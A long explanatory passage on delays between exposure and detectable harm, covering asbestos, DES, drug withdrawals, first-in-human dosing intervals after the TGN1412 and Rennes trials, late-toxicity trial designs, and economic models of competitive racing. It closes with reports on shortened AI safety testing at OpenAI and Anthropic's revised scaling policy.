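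Britain acted on the first of these signs in 1931 with regulations that required factories to control dust, but they mostly left out the much larger number of people who installed or cut asbestos products. Asbestosis was also an imperfect early indicator because it usually requires heavy exposure, whereas some of the South African mesothelioma patients had only lived near the mines as children. British experts based the new dust limit they proposed in 1968 on the risk of asbestosis, but a limit strict enough to prevent most asbestosis could still allow many cases of mesothelioma.

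British imports of asbestos peaked in the early 1970s. The government banned blue and brown asbestos, the most dangerous types, in the mid-1980s and white asbestos in 1999. Official statistics record 153 mesothelioma deaths in 1968 and an average of about 2,500 a year between 2012 and 2020. Deaths therefore peaked about forty years after imports. Almost 2,300 people still died of mesothelioma in 2022, more than two decades after the last ban.

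Asbestos use in the United States peaked in 1973 at about 800,000 tonnes. Mesothelioma killed 2,479 Americans in 1999 and 2,597 in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency announced a general ban in 1989, but a court overturned most of it two years later. The agency did not ban white asbestos, the only type still in use, until 2024.

A long lag makes it possible to forecast deaths that past exposure has already made likely. In *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, Peto, Hodgson and colleagues (1995) compared death rates among men born in different periods and assumed that the rates in each generation would rise with age in the same way. They predicted that deaths among men would peak in about 2020 at between 2,700 and 3,300 a year. About 2,100 men died of mesothelioma in 2020, more than a fifth below the bottom of that range. In 2005, Peto and other researchers had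 revised the forecast to a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year between 2011 and 2015, which was close to what happened. The 1995 forecast was still correct that deaths would keep rising for many years after exposure had fallen.

### DES and harm to the next generation

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Like thalidomide, it harmed children whose mothers took it during pregnancy, but the most serious effect did not appear until the daughters were teenagers or young women.

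Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the vagina*, investigated eight patients aged 15 to 22 in Boston with a cancer that doctors rarely saw in people so young. The mothers of seven had taken DES while pregnant with them, compared with none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group. Most of the patients had fallen ill since 1966, so the recognition lag was only about five years, and the rarity of the disease again helped keep it short. The FDA advised doctors against using DES in pregnancy seven months after the paper appeared, though some European countries kept using it for years. About one exposed daughter in a thousand develops the cancer.

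Doctors had good reason to stop prescribing DES much sooner, even without evidence of harm. In 1953, researchers in Chicago published a trial in which about 840 pregnant women took DES and about 800 took a dummy pill. The drug did not prevent miscarriage. Evidence about whether a treatment works often arrives long before evidence about its slowest harms. If doctors had stopped when the trial showed no benefit, they would have prevented eighteen years of exposure.

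### The three lags compared

| Case | Manifestation lag | Recognition lag | Response lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thalidomide, birth defects | About 8 months | About 2 years once use in pregnancy became common; nearly 5 years from the first affected birth | 12 days in Germany after Lenz's call; about 14 months in Spain |
| Asbestos, mesothelioma | Median of 32 years or more | Uncertain, because doctors seldom diagnosed the cancer before the 1950s | About 25 years in Britain from the 1960 study to the ban on blue and brown asbestos; 39 years to the ban on white |
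| DES, cancer in daughters | About 15 to 22 years in the first cases | About 5 years | 7 months in the United States; longer in parts of Europe |

Better records would have helped most with thalidomide. With DES, they could have shortened the twenty or more years between the first prescriptions and the warning by a few years at most. Asbestos harm took the longest of the three to appear, and the further delay in responding to it was longer than the time from thalidomide's first injury to its withdrawal.

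### How typical are these cases?

All three cases are famous because they went badly, so studies that follow every new drug give a better idea of how long safety problems usually take to emerge.

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) covers 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 56 of them, or about 10 per cent, had been withdrawn for safety reasons or had received a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. Because many of the drugs had been on sale for only a few years, Lasser and colleagues adjusted for time on the market and estimated that 20 per cent would be withdrawn or receive a new boxed warning within 25 years. Half of the new warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

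Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, looked at 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They used a broader definition of a problem, which also included safety announcements to doctors and the public. During a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one problem. The median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years, about as long as thalidomide was on sale in Germany.

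Withdrawals took much longer in the study by Onakpoya and colleagues described earlier, where even the first report of harm came a median of 8 years after launch. That study included drugs from many countries, some first sold long before modern drug regulation. It also started from drugs that had been withdrawn, however long that took, whereas Lasser and colleagues could count only withdrawals within 25 years of approval.

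Faster approval may lead to more problems after launch. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law that set deadlines for FDA reviews. Within sixteen years of approval, about 27 per cent of the later drugs had received a new boxed warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21 per cent of the earlier ones. Better monitoring could explain some of this increase, since doctors and regulators may have noticed more of the harm.

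In many of these cases, as with thalidomide, the harm did not take years to appear. Rofecoxib (Vioxx), an arthritis painkiller, went on sale in the United States in May 1999. Researchers published warnings about heart attacks from 2000, but the manufacturer did not withdraw the drug until September 2004. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one had no particular reason to suspect the drug. To detect the increase, researchers had to compare large groups of patients who did and did not take it. A common illness can therefore take longer to trace to its cause than a rare deformity, even if it appears just as quickly.

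These medians probably make harm seem to emerge sooner than it does, because researchers can count only the harms discovered before their study ends. Downing and colleagues stopped counting in 2017. If a drug approved in 2008 causes cancer in patients' daughters at age 20, as DES did, the first cases will not appear until about 2028.

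## How do drug trials decide how long to wait between doses?

In a first-in-human trial, where people take a new drug for the first time, researchers choose the gaps between doses and set them out in a written plan, called the protocol, which a regulator must approve before the trial can start. By contrast, nobody chose the gaps between thalidomide's national launches so that one country could learn from another.

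In a process called dose escalation, researchers give a small first group, or cohort, a dose they expect to be too low to do harm. If all goes well, the next cohort takes a higher dose, and so on up to a planned maximum. Researchers usually begin with single doses and then start again from a low level with repeated daily doses, because a drug can build up in the body. Many participants are healthy volunteers, who take the risk with no prospect of medical benefit.

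Within a cohort, one person, known as the sentinel, can take the drug before the others. After dosing a cohort, researchers watch everyone in it for a fixed period, then review the results before raising the dose. No single interval suits every drug. In its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), the European Medicines Agency asks companies to base the wait after the first volunteer on how the body processes the drug, how the drug affects the body, and how much about the drug is still uncertain.

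### Ten minutes between volunteers

TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulated the immune system's T cells, had caused no detectable toxic effects in animals. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in its first human trial. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports what happened to the six who received the drug.

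The six men received infusions of 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, starting at 8 a.m. and spaced ten minutes apart. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes. Five men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours, and within 12 to 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

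With infusions ten minutes apart, the eighth began 70 minutes after the first. The earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so at least five of the eight men had started theirs before anyone could have reported a headache, and the sixth was due to start at that moment. If the researchers had given the drug to one man and waited two hours, they would probably have seen him fall ill. If they had waited until the next day, they would have known how serious the reaction was, and five men would have escaped it.

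Some of the evidence also reached the doctors late. Blood samples taken eight hours after the infusion showed that the median count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had fallen by 97 per cent. But under the protocol, the samples went to an outside laboratory, so the doctors did not have the results while the men were getting worse.

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff in April 2006, and the group reported that December (Royal Statistical Society, 2007). For novel and potentially riskier drugs, it recommended giving the first dose to only one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before giving the drug to anyone else (CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on such trials in 2007.

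### A dose given the morning after

The next disaster happened in a trial with much longer gaps. BIA 10-2474, a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked an enzyme called FAAH. The contractor Biotrial tested it in Rennes. Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm, and other cohorts then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days. On 6 January 2016, 19 days after the 20 mg cohort had finished, six volunteers began taking 50 mg a day.

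d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), in *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, the official French inquiry, reconstructed the next few days. On Sunday 10 January, the day of the fifth dose, one man reported minor symptoms in the morning that seemed to pass. At about 6.30 p.m. other volunteers told staff that he looked unwell. A doctor found alarming signs, and at 8.23 p.m. Biotrial asked for his transfer to hospital.

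The sick man's condition stayed worrying overnight and worsened early on Monday morning. The hospital called a junior neurologist back to him at 7.30. Nobody at Biotrial had asked the hospital about him when the other five began taking their sixth dose at 8 a.m. A Biotrial doctor telephoned at about 9 a.m. By 9.56, the man's score on a 15-point scale of consciousness had fallen from 14 to 8. He later died. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had symptoms when they left hospital.

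Biotrial argued that the hospital had a duty to keep it informed, and that no significant medical news was known at 8 a.m. d'Autume and Duhamel rejected this because Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link with the drug in its transfer letter. They thought Biotrial's doctors should therefore have asked for news before giving anyone another dose. When the inspectors asked why the doctors had not, one answer was that nobody had thought to do so.

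d'Autume and Duhamel counted this as the first of three major failings. Biotrial also gave the remaining volunteers no information about the sick man and did not ask whether they still consented. And the companies did not formally report the case to the French medicines agency, ANSM, until 14 January, three days after they stopped giving the drug.

Nobody knows how much harm the sixth dose did. An expert committee set up by ANSM concluded that the damage depended on the total amount taken over several days. Its *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) suggests that the drug gradually accumulated in the brain until it reached a critical concentration. The volunteers who fell ill had taken 250 or 300 mg in total, while those in the 20 mg cohort had taken 200 mg over ten days without apparent injury.

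If the committee is right, the drug caused harm only beyond a threshold that the earlier volunteers had not crossed. A longer pause after the 20 mg cohort would then have revealed nothing, and the 19 days of waiting came at the wrong point in the trial. Doctors later examined and scanned the earlier volunteers and found no damage they could link to the drug. All six people who received the drug in the 50 mg cohort took it at the same time each day, with no sentinel dosed ahead of the others.

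Suppose instead that one volunteer had started a day before the other five and had fallen ill on the evening of the fifth dose. The others would by then have taken four doses, or 200 mg, and stopping at once would have spared them the last 100 mg they actually took. That might have prevented their injuries, but a total of 200 mg is less reassuring over four days than over ten, because the body has less time to clear the drug. A head start of ten days, the length of the whole course, would have protected them much better. Even then, the volunteer who started first might have been the one person of the six who had no symptoms.

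Better use of data could also have helped. The plan based each increase on blood measurements from two cohorts earlier, so the decision to give 50 mg relied on measurements at 10 mg. Measurements at 20 mg, which were not yet available, later contributed to evidence that the amount of drug in the blood rose faster than the dose from 20 mg upwards. The last increase was also proportionally the largest, at 2.5 times, although the committee estimated that 5 mg already blocked FAAH almost completely. The experts said the dose rose too abruptly when the escalation should have been most cautious.

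### What the European guideline requires

D'Autume and Duhamel acknowledged that the Rennes protocol broke no rule. France introduced new rules on safety reporting and the authorisation of trial sites, according to Pink Sheet's *Better Risk Assessment And Dose Determination Key To EMA's Plans*. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017, with effect from February 2018. Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design* says the draft revision took account of lessons from Rennes.

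| Decision | Rennes, repeated doses | European guideline since 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a cohort | All volunteers together | One person takes the drug first, with one on placebo if the trial uses it |
| Raising the dose | Blood measurements from two cohorts earlier | Review of the cohort just treated and all earlier ones |
| Stopping | Severe reactions in half the cohort | One serious reaction, or severe reactions in two people |
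| After a serious reaction | Others took the next dose uninformed | Researchers tell participants before the next dose |

Under these rules, a reaction is "serious" if, for example, it threatens life or puts someone in hospital, while a "severe" reaction may only prevent normal activities. Under the stopping rule in the table, the first volunteer's transfer to hospital would have halted dosing on the Sunday evening. The Rennes protocol had no threshold for serious reactions and no rule for stopping within a cohort.

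The European Medicines Agency also anticipates harm that appears after researchers have decided to raise the dose. In its example, they base that decision on 48 hours of safety data, and a volunteer then falls ill on the seventh day. The 48-hour review comes too early to detect this, so the agency asks researchers to review all previous cohorts again before each further increase. Researchers may extend a review within limits set in advance, but they must submit a formal amendment to shorten one.

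Follow-up may need to continue after the drug has left the blood. BIA 10-2474 still partly blocked the enzyme FAAH 72 hours after a dose, when almost none of the drug remained in the plasma. For drugs that act on an enzyme, the agency suggests monitoring people until the enzyme's activity has returned to normal or to an acceptable level.

Companies still have to judge which interval is "adequate". They may also skip the sentinel if they can justify it, and in some cases raise the dose without a full set of blood measurements. A company that expected a drug to act within hours could follow the guideline and still wait only 24 hours between doses, which might not have been enough in Rennes.

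### When the window is too short

In 1993, American researchers were testing fialuridine, an antiviral drug, in 15 patients with chronic hepatitis B. The drug had seemed promising in earlier trials, which lasted two or four weeks. This trial was meant to last 24 weeks, with check-ups every week or two.

In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients became severely ill, some getting worse after their last dose. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995), who described the trial in *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine*, thought the drug had damaged mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

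Checking patients more often during the four-week trials would probably not have revealed this, and a longer pause afterward might not have either, if the damage required months of treatment. Researchers can, however, stage the length of treatment as well as the dose, by letting one or two patients reach eight weeks and then twelve before the rest follow.

The patients' illness also made the harm harder to recognise. When a drug suppresses hepatitis B, signs of liver inflammation can rise temporarily as the body clears infected cells, so a doctor could mistake early damage for a sign that the treatment was working. After the deaths, the FDA proposed stricter reporting of serious events in trials, and developers of similar antivirals began to test for damage to mitochondria.

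### Using incomplete results

If researchers test six cohorts in turn and watch each for 12 weeks before deciding what to do next, the observation alone takes 72 weeks. Such long waits are a common problem in cancer research, where patients cannot wait long for treatment and researchers aim to find the dose at which an acceptable share of patients, often about a quarter, suffer serious toxicity.

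Many such trials use the continual reassessment method. Researchers first guess the risk of toxicity for each dose, then update all the guesses after each result and give the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. The original method requires a complete result from each patient. Cheung and Chappell (2000) adapted it to use incomplete results in the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM).

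In the simplest version, a patient who has gone *u* weeks of a *T*-week window without toxicity gets the weight *w* = *u*/*T*. Someone seen for 3 of 12 weeks therefore counts as a quarter of a complete result. If the risk at that patient's dose is *p*, the probability of seeing no toxicity so far is

1 − *wp*.

This is the earlier formula for the chance of a quiet period after a step, with *w* in place of *F*(*t*), the share of harms that would have shown by time *t*. A patient who has already suffered toxicity counts in full.

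To see what difference the weights make, suppose a trial has three doses, and the researchers initially guess that the risks of toxicity are 10, 25 and 40 per cent. Their target is 25 per cent. Six patients have taken the middle dose. One has suffered toxicity, two have completed 12 weeks without it, and three have gone only 3 weeks without it.

If the researchers treat the last three as complete, the estimated risk at the middle dose is one in six, or 17 per cent. With the weights, it is the value of *p* that makes the observed results most probable, which means maximising

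*p*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *p*/4)³.

The answer is about 28 per cent. To extend either estimate to the other doses, the researchers raise all three initial guesses to the same power, chosen to fit the result at the middle dose. (TITE-CRM usually combines the results with a prior as well, which this example leaves out.)

| Treatment of the three recent patients | Risk at middle dose | Risk at highest dose | Next patient's dose |
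| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as complete | 17% | 31% | Highest |
| Weight of one quarter | 28% | 43% | Middle |
| Leave out | 33% | 48% | Middle |

With the weights, the researchers keep to the middle dose rather than raising it based on three patients who have had little time to fall ill. They can also treat the next patient immediately instead of waiting nine weeks.

### Speed and overdoses

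Continuing to enrol patients can still expose more of them to a harmful dose. Suppose a dose causes toxicity in half of patients, at a time equally likely to fall anywhere in the 12 weeks. If researchers treat one patient at a time and wait for each result, they will on average treat two patients over 18 weeks before the first toxicity appears. If they instead treat a new patient every two weeks, the first toxicity appears after about 7 weeks, but by then they have treated about four patients, so roughly twice as many people are injured.

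TITE-CRM limits this by raising the dose more slowly when many results are incomplete. In Cheung and Chappell's simulations, it was about as accurate and safe as the original method and much faster. A trial that would have taken up to 12 years could finish in two to four years.

Bekele, Ji and colleagues (2008), in *Monitoring late-onset toxicities in phase I trials using predicted risks*, addressed concerns about TITE-CRM's safety with a rule that suspends enrolment when the predicted risk to the next patient is too high. In simulations, trials with this rule were safer than those with TITE-CRM, especially when patients arrived quickly, but took longer on average.

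A newer design, TITE-BOIN, lets researchers look up each decision in a table prepared before the trial. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2018) compared it with TITE-CRM in *Time-to-Event Bayesian Optimal Interval Design to Accelerate Phase I Trials*. The two designs were about equally good at finding the right dose, but TITE-BOIN gave fewer patients too high a dose. TITE-CRM, which raises the dose more aggressively, was less likely to give patients too low a dose. Too low a dose can also do serious harm to someone with advanced cancer, so neither design is better for every trial.

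All these designs depend on the chosen window. The simple weights assume that toxicity is equally likely at any time within it. If only 5 per cent of toxicities appeared in the first three weeks, a patient followed for three weeks should have a weight of 0.05, and the estimated risk in the example would be 32 per cent instead of 28. Researchers can change the weights if they know when toxicities tend to appear, but no weighting accounts for harm that appears after the window ends. A 12-week window would have ended just before the first liver failure in the fialuridine trial.

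### Why trials can wait, and when waiting fails

Researchers can keep to such intervals partly because a first trial is small. The Rennes trial was to include 128 people at a single centre, and after the accident doctors could contact everyone who had taken the drug. Researchers also control each dose and know roughly how long the drug stays in the body, which gives them a starting point for setting the interval. They can agree on a stopping rule before anyone has an interest in explaining away a bad result, and a regulator can refuse if the company wants to shorten the wait.

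But a regulator's veto protects people only if the regulator examines the right question. Before approving the trial, ANSM asked Bial for more information about the drug's chemistry and its effects on other enzymes, but neither ANSM nor the ethics committee commented on how the dose would increase. d'Autume and Duhamel were also concerned about how closely the committee worked with Biotrial, which had submitted 55 of the 72 drug trials the committee reviewed between 2013 and 2015.

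Researchers also depend on volunteers to report how they feel. d'Autume and Duhamel cite evidence that people in early trials may under-report side effects and tend to stay in a trial once they have joined. Two volunteers in the 10 mg cohort had episodes of blurred vision lasting 10 to 30 minutes. The investigators did not consider them important, partly because nobody at higher doses reported this. d'Autume and Duhamel thought the episodes should have led to closer neurological monitoring, but not to stopping the trial.

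Small trials are easier to control, but they can miss harms that affect only some people. All six men who received TGN1412 reacted, so any one of them would have served as a warning. If a drug harms one person in ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that a single sentinel will be unharmed, and a 53 per cent chance that all six people who take the drug in a typical cohort will be. Researchers may then wait as long as they planned, see no harm, and raise the dose. Rarer and slower harms often come to light only after approval, when many more people are taking the drug and nobody delays the next dose to wait for earlier results.

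## Why do competitors take the next step before the last has been judged?

Unlike the company behind a first-in-human trial, a firm in a competitive market does not control every step, and often no regulator makes it wait. Three things affect how long it waits. It may lose its lead if it waits. Much of the harm from a hasty step may fall on other people, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. And when one firm finds out whether a step is safe, its rivals can often use the answer without doing the work themselves.

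Competitors wait less between steps when they fear losing a lead or can leave others to bear the harm. Shared information discourages firms from paying for tests, but it can also make them reluctant to go first.

### How rivalry changes the wait

Take the earlier waiting example with a mean latency of two years, a 20 per cent chance of harm, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100. Let *ρ* be the yearly cost of delay and *s* the share of the harm that the firm itself bears. A plan to wait *w* years and go ahead if no harm has appeared is then worth, to the firm,

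*V*(*w*) = e^(−*ρw*) (8 − 20*s*e^(−*w*/2)).

When *ρ* was 5 per cent and the firm bore all the harm, the best wait was 6.6 years and the plan was worth 5.2.

Now suppose that a rival could take the market at any moment, and would on average do so after about a year. This raises the cost of delay to about 100 per cent a year. (The rate is continuous, so a gain postponed by one year keeps 37 per cent of its value.) Setting the rate of change of *V* to zero gives the best wait:

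*w* = 2 ln(20*s*(*ρ* + 0.5) / 8*ρ*),

or no wait at all if the result is negative. With *ρ* = 1 and *s* = 1, this is 2 ln(3.75), or 2.6 years. The plan is then worth e^(−2.64) × (8 − 5.33), or about 0.2.

A firm that bears all the harm still waits 2.6 years, even though rivalry has destroyed almost all the value of the step. Even if delay cost far more, the firm would still wait the 1.8 years it needs to break even, and would rather lose the market than go sooner.

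If the firm bears only 30 per cent of the harm, going at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the step is worthwhile even without a wait. The best wait is still 2 ln(1.125) years, or about three months. If the firm bears 10 per cent, the formula gives a negative wait, so the firm goes at once.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Best wait if delay costs 5% a year | Best wait if delay costs 100% a year |
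| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 2.0 years | None |

A firm with no rival would wait two years before taking the next step, even if it bore only a tenth of the harm. The wait disappears only when a firm both has a rival and bears only part of the harm.

Suppose that society bears all the harm and loses 5 per cent a year from delay. If a firm waits 2.6 years, its plan is worth 2.3 to society, less than half of what the best wait would give. If it waits only three months, the plan produces an expected loss of 9.7 for society, because the chance that the step is harmful has fallen only from 20 to 18 per cent by then.

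The firm's share of the harm matters only relative to its share of the benefit. A firm that bore 30 per cent of the harm and received 30 per cent of the benefit would wait as long as one that bore all the harm and received all the benefit.

A law that makes firms pay for the harm they cause can lead them to wait longer between steps, but its effect is limited by how much they can pay. If a firm with assets of 30 causes a loss of 100, other people bear at least 70. The law has even less effect when harm is slow to appear, since the firm may have closed by the time anyone can sue.

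### When a rival will go anyway

A firm may also argue that holding back prevents nothing, because a rival will take the same step. Suppose two firms must each decide now whether to go or hold back. If the step is safe, a firm that goes alone gains 10, and if both go they gain 5 each. If the step is harmful, the harm is the same whether one firm goes or both do. The table gives the expected result for one of the firms.

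| Share of the harm each firm counts as its own | Neither goes | Both go | It goes alone | Only its rival goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | −16 | −12 | −20 |
| 30% | 0 | −2 | 2 | −6 |
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

If the harm is a catastrophe that would hit everybody, both firms may weigh all of it when deciding whether to take the next step. Each should then hold back if it expects the other to, and go ahead if it expects the other to go ahead. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise to hold back can work here if each firm can check that the other is keeping it.

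At 30 per cent, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Each would gain by breaking a promise to wait, so somebody has to enforce it. At 10 per cent, both firms gain from going ahead, while everyone else expects to lose 16. The firms would not want an agreement, so only an outsider could restrain them.

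The argument that a rival will go anyway resembles Liski and Salanié's fatalism and depends on a similar assumption, that a second firm's step adds little to the harm. In the top row, the expected harm is already 20, and joining the rival brings an expected gain of 4. If a second step would increase the expected harm by more than 4, or a fifth, the firm should hold back even though its rival has gone.

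### Who finds out, and who goes first?

Suppose a test could immediately reveal whether the step is harmful. The test would raise the plan's value from 6 to 8 for the firm that bears a tenth of the harm and takes the step at once, so that firm would pay at most 2 for it. Society would gain 20, because an expected loss of 12 would become an expected gain of 8. If the results are public, a rival benefits without paying, so each firm would prefer that the other run the test.

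When people can learn about a technology only from its use, sharing what they learn can slow its adoption. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, study many small firms or consumers, each deciding when, if ever, to adopt a new technology. They can't undo the decision, and they don't know whether the technology is good or bad. Each adopter keeps producing public evidence, so everyone learns faster as more adopt.

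Each firm considers what it could learn by waiting, but ignores what its own adoption would teach the others. It adopts once the probability that the technology is good reaches

*β* × loss / ((*β* − 1) × gain + *β* × loss), where *β* = ½(1 + √(1 + 8*rσ*²/*q*)).

Here *q* is the share of firms that have already adopted, *r* is the discount rate, and *σ* measures how noisy the evidence is. The gain and loss are those of the next firm in line. In one of the paper's numerical examples, *r* is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.5. When a tenth of firms have adopted, the next one stands to gain 0.9 or lose 0.5. If it could learn nothing by waiting, it would adopt once the probability of a gain reached 36 per cent. Because it can learn from the other firms, it waits until that probability reaches 67 per cent.

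A planner who wanted the best total outcome would have firms adopt sooner. At the start, the planner would ask some to adopt at an expected loss, because their experience would help later adopters. Once most firms had adopted, few would be left to benefit from more evidence, and the planner would be more cautious than people who could not learn at all. Laiho and colleagues also find that better evidence can make the problem worse, because no firm wants to adopt early if other early adopters would quickly reveal the truth.

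The model is a good counterexample to the idea that independent firms always move too fast, but it applies only to some markets, because in it each firm bears its own loss and gains nothing by being first. An AI developer may hope to win customers by releasing first, and other people may suffer much of the harm. The planner's faster expansion also means that if the technology turns out to be bad, more firms will have adopted it by the time anyone is sure.

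### A race in which results arrive late

In *Racing with a rearview mirror*, Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) add a prize for being first. Investors arrive one after another, and each decides how much of a fixed budget to put into a research project that may be impossible. If it is possible, each investment has some chance of succeeding, but the result arrives only after a lag. The first investor to succeed takes the whole prize, and the race ends.

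The search for planets around other stars illustrates the problem. A doctoral student who joined the search in the early 1980s risked finding nothing, or finding a planet just after another team did. By 1992, when Didier Queloz began his doctorate, a decade of failure had made success look less likely but had also discouraged many competitors. He and Michel Mayor announced their discovery of a planet in 1995 and later won a Nobel Prize.

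In the model, an investor considers the probability *p* that the project is possible and the amount *K* that others have invested too recently for the results to be known. Any of those investments may already have won. The chance that the prize exists and is still available is

*p* × e^(−*λK*),

where *λ* is the rate at which investment produces success. Investors stop when this falls below a threshold, roughly the cost of investing divided by *λ*.

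In one example, the lag is one period and the threshold is about 29 per cent. If *p* starts at 40 per cent, investors spend everything they have for about half a period. By then so many results are pending that nobody else wants to join, and investment stops until the first results are due. If those are failures, investment resumes at 40 per cent of its original level. The cycle then repeats, with less investment each time. Doubling the lag would make each break almost three times as long.

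Late results can slow the race. Klein and colleagues also consider investors who can choose when to invest. If the lag is long enough and the project looks promising enough, a group invests at once, everyone waits for the results, and another group invests only if the first has failed. Competitors then space their investments as a careful planner would space the steps of a drug trial.

But in this model, investors are slow to learn about a rival's success. They hold back because a rival may already have won, not because an earlier step may have injured someone. A hidden harm to the public would not make them stop unless they expected to pay for it.

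Optimism also makes breaks less likely. If *p* started at 90 per cent in the same example, investment would decline gradually without stopping unless the lag were longer than about 1.6 periods. Developers who are confident of a large prize may therefore keep investing through a lag that would lead less confident developers to stop.

The model also partly supports the usual worry about racing. If no success arrives, investors put in the same total as a single funding agency would, but they invest too much of it early. The agency can wait for results and invest later, while each investor has only one chance to invest.

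### Nuclear plants ordered before smaller ones had run

In the early 1960s, the largest commercial nuclear plant in the United States, Indian Point in New York, produced under 300 megawatts of electricity. In December 1963, a New Jersey utility announced it would buy a 515-megawatt plant, Oyster Creek, from General Electric at a fixed price. Westinghouse, General Electric's main rival, offered other utilities similar terms. In June 1966, the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors for Browns Ferry in Alabama, each almost 1,100 megawatts, or about four times the size of Indian Point.

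American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967. Oyster Creek did not enter commercial service until December 1969, and the first Browns Ferry reactor followed in 1974. Utilities had therefore committed to very large plants like Browns Ferry before anyone had operated large ones like Oyster Creek. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the fixed-price contracts, and later plants cost their owners far more than expected.

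The reactors' larger size also created a new safety problem. Engineers had relied on a strong containment building to hold radioactive material if a reactor's core melted. Around 1966, government advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building. Years of safe operation at small plants could not have shown whether the building would hold in such a meltdown.

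Bupp and Derian, in *Light Water* (1978), argued that buyers had treated the manufacturers' cost estimates as fact. Morone and Woodhouse, in *The Demise of Nuclear Energy?* (1989), blamed a rush to scale up one design before people had learned from smaller plants. David Collingridge, in *The Management of Scale* (1992), emphasised that huge units with long construction times make mistakes slow to discover and expensive to correct.

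Others gave more weight to regulation. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff attributed much of the increase in costs to stricter safety and environmental standards, which regulators introduced as the number of reactors grew. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that many of the new requirements were excessive and blamed them for long construction delays. These explanations partly overlap, since some of the new rules were a response to the risks of larger reactors. Rivalry was also not the only reason reactors got larger. Utilities were buying larger coal plants at the time too, because they expected them to produce cheaper electricity.

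### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless". City AM linked the cut to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

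OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that developers later change. The company said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

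Automation could make up for a shorter test in some cases. If testers take a month on average to find a certain flaw, six months gives them a 99.8 per cent chance of finding it and one week gives them 21 per cent. Tools that let them work 26 times as fast would make one week as good as six months. But such tools can't speed up a harm that appears only after people have used a model for months. A six-month test might also miss that harm, though it would have a better chance of catching it than a one-week test.

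The report is good evidence that some testers felt hurried, but weaker evidence of why. Its sources were people inside or close to the company, and the six months given to testing GPT-4 may have been unusually long.

Later complaints suggest continuing pressure, but none gives a new figure for testing time. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes his statement that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The following month, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

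### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's decision is clearer evidence, because the company gave competition as a reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a more flexible one. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

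The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

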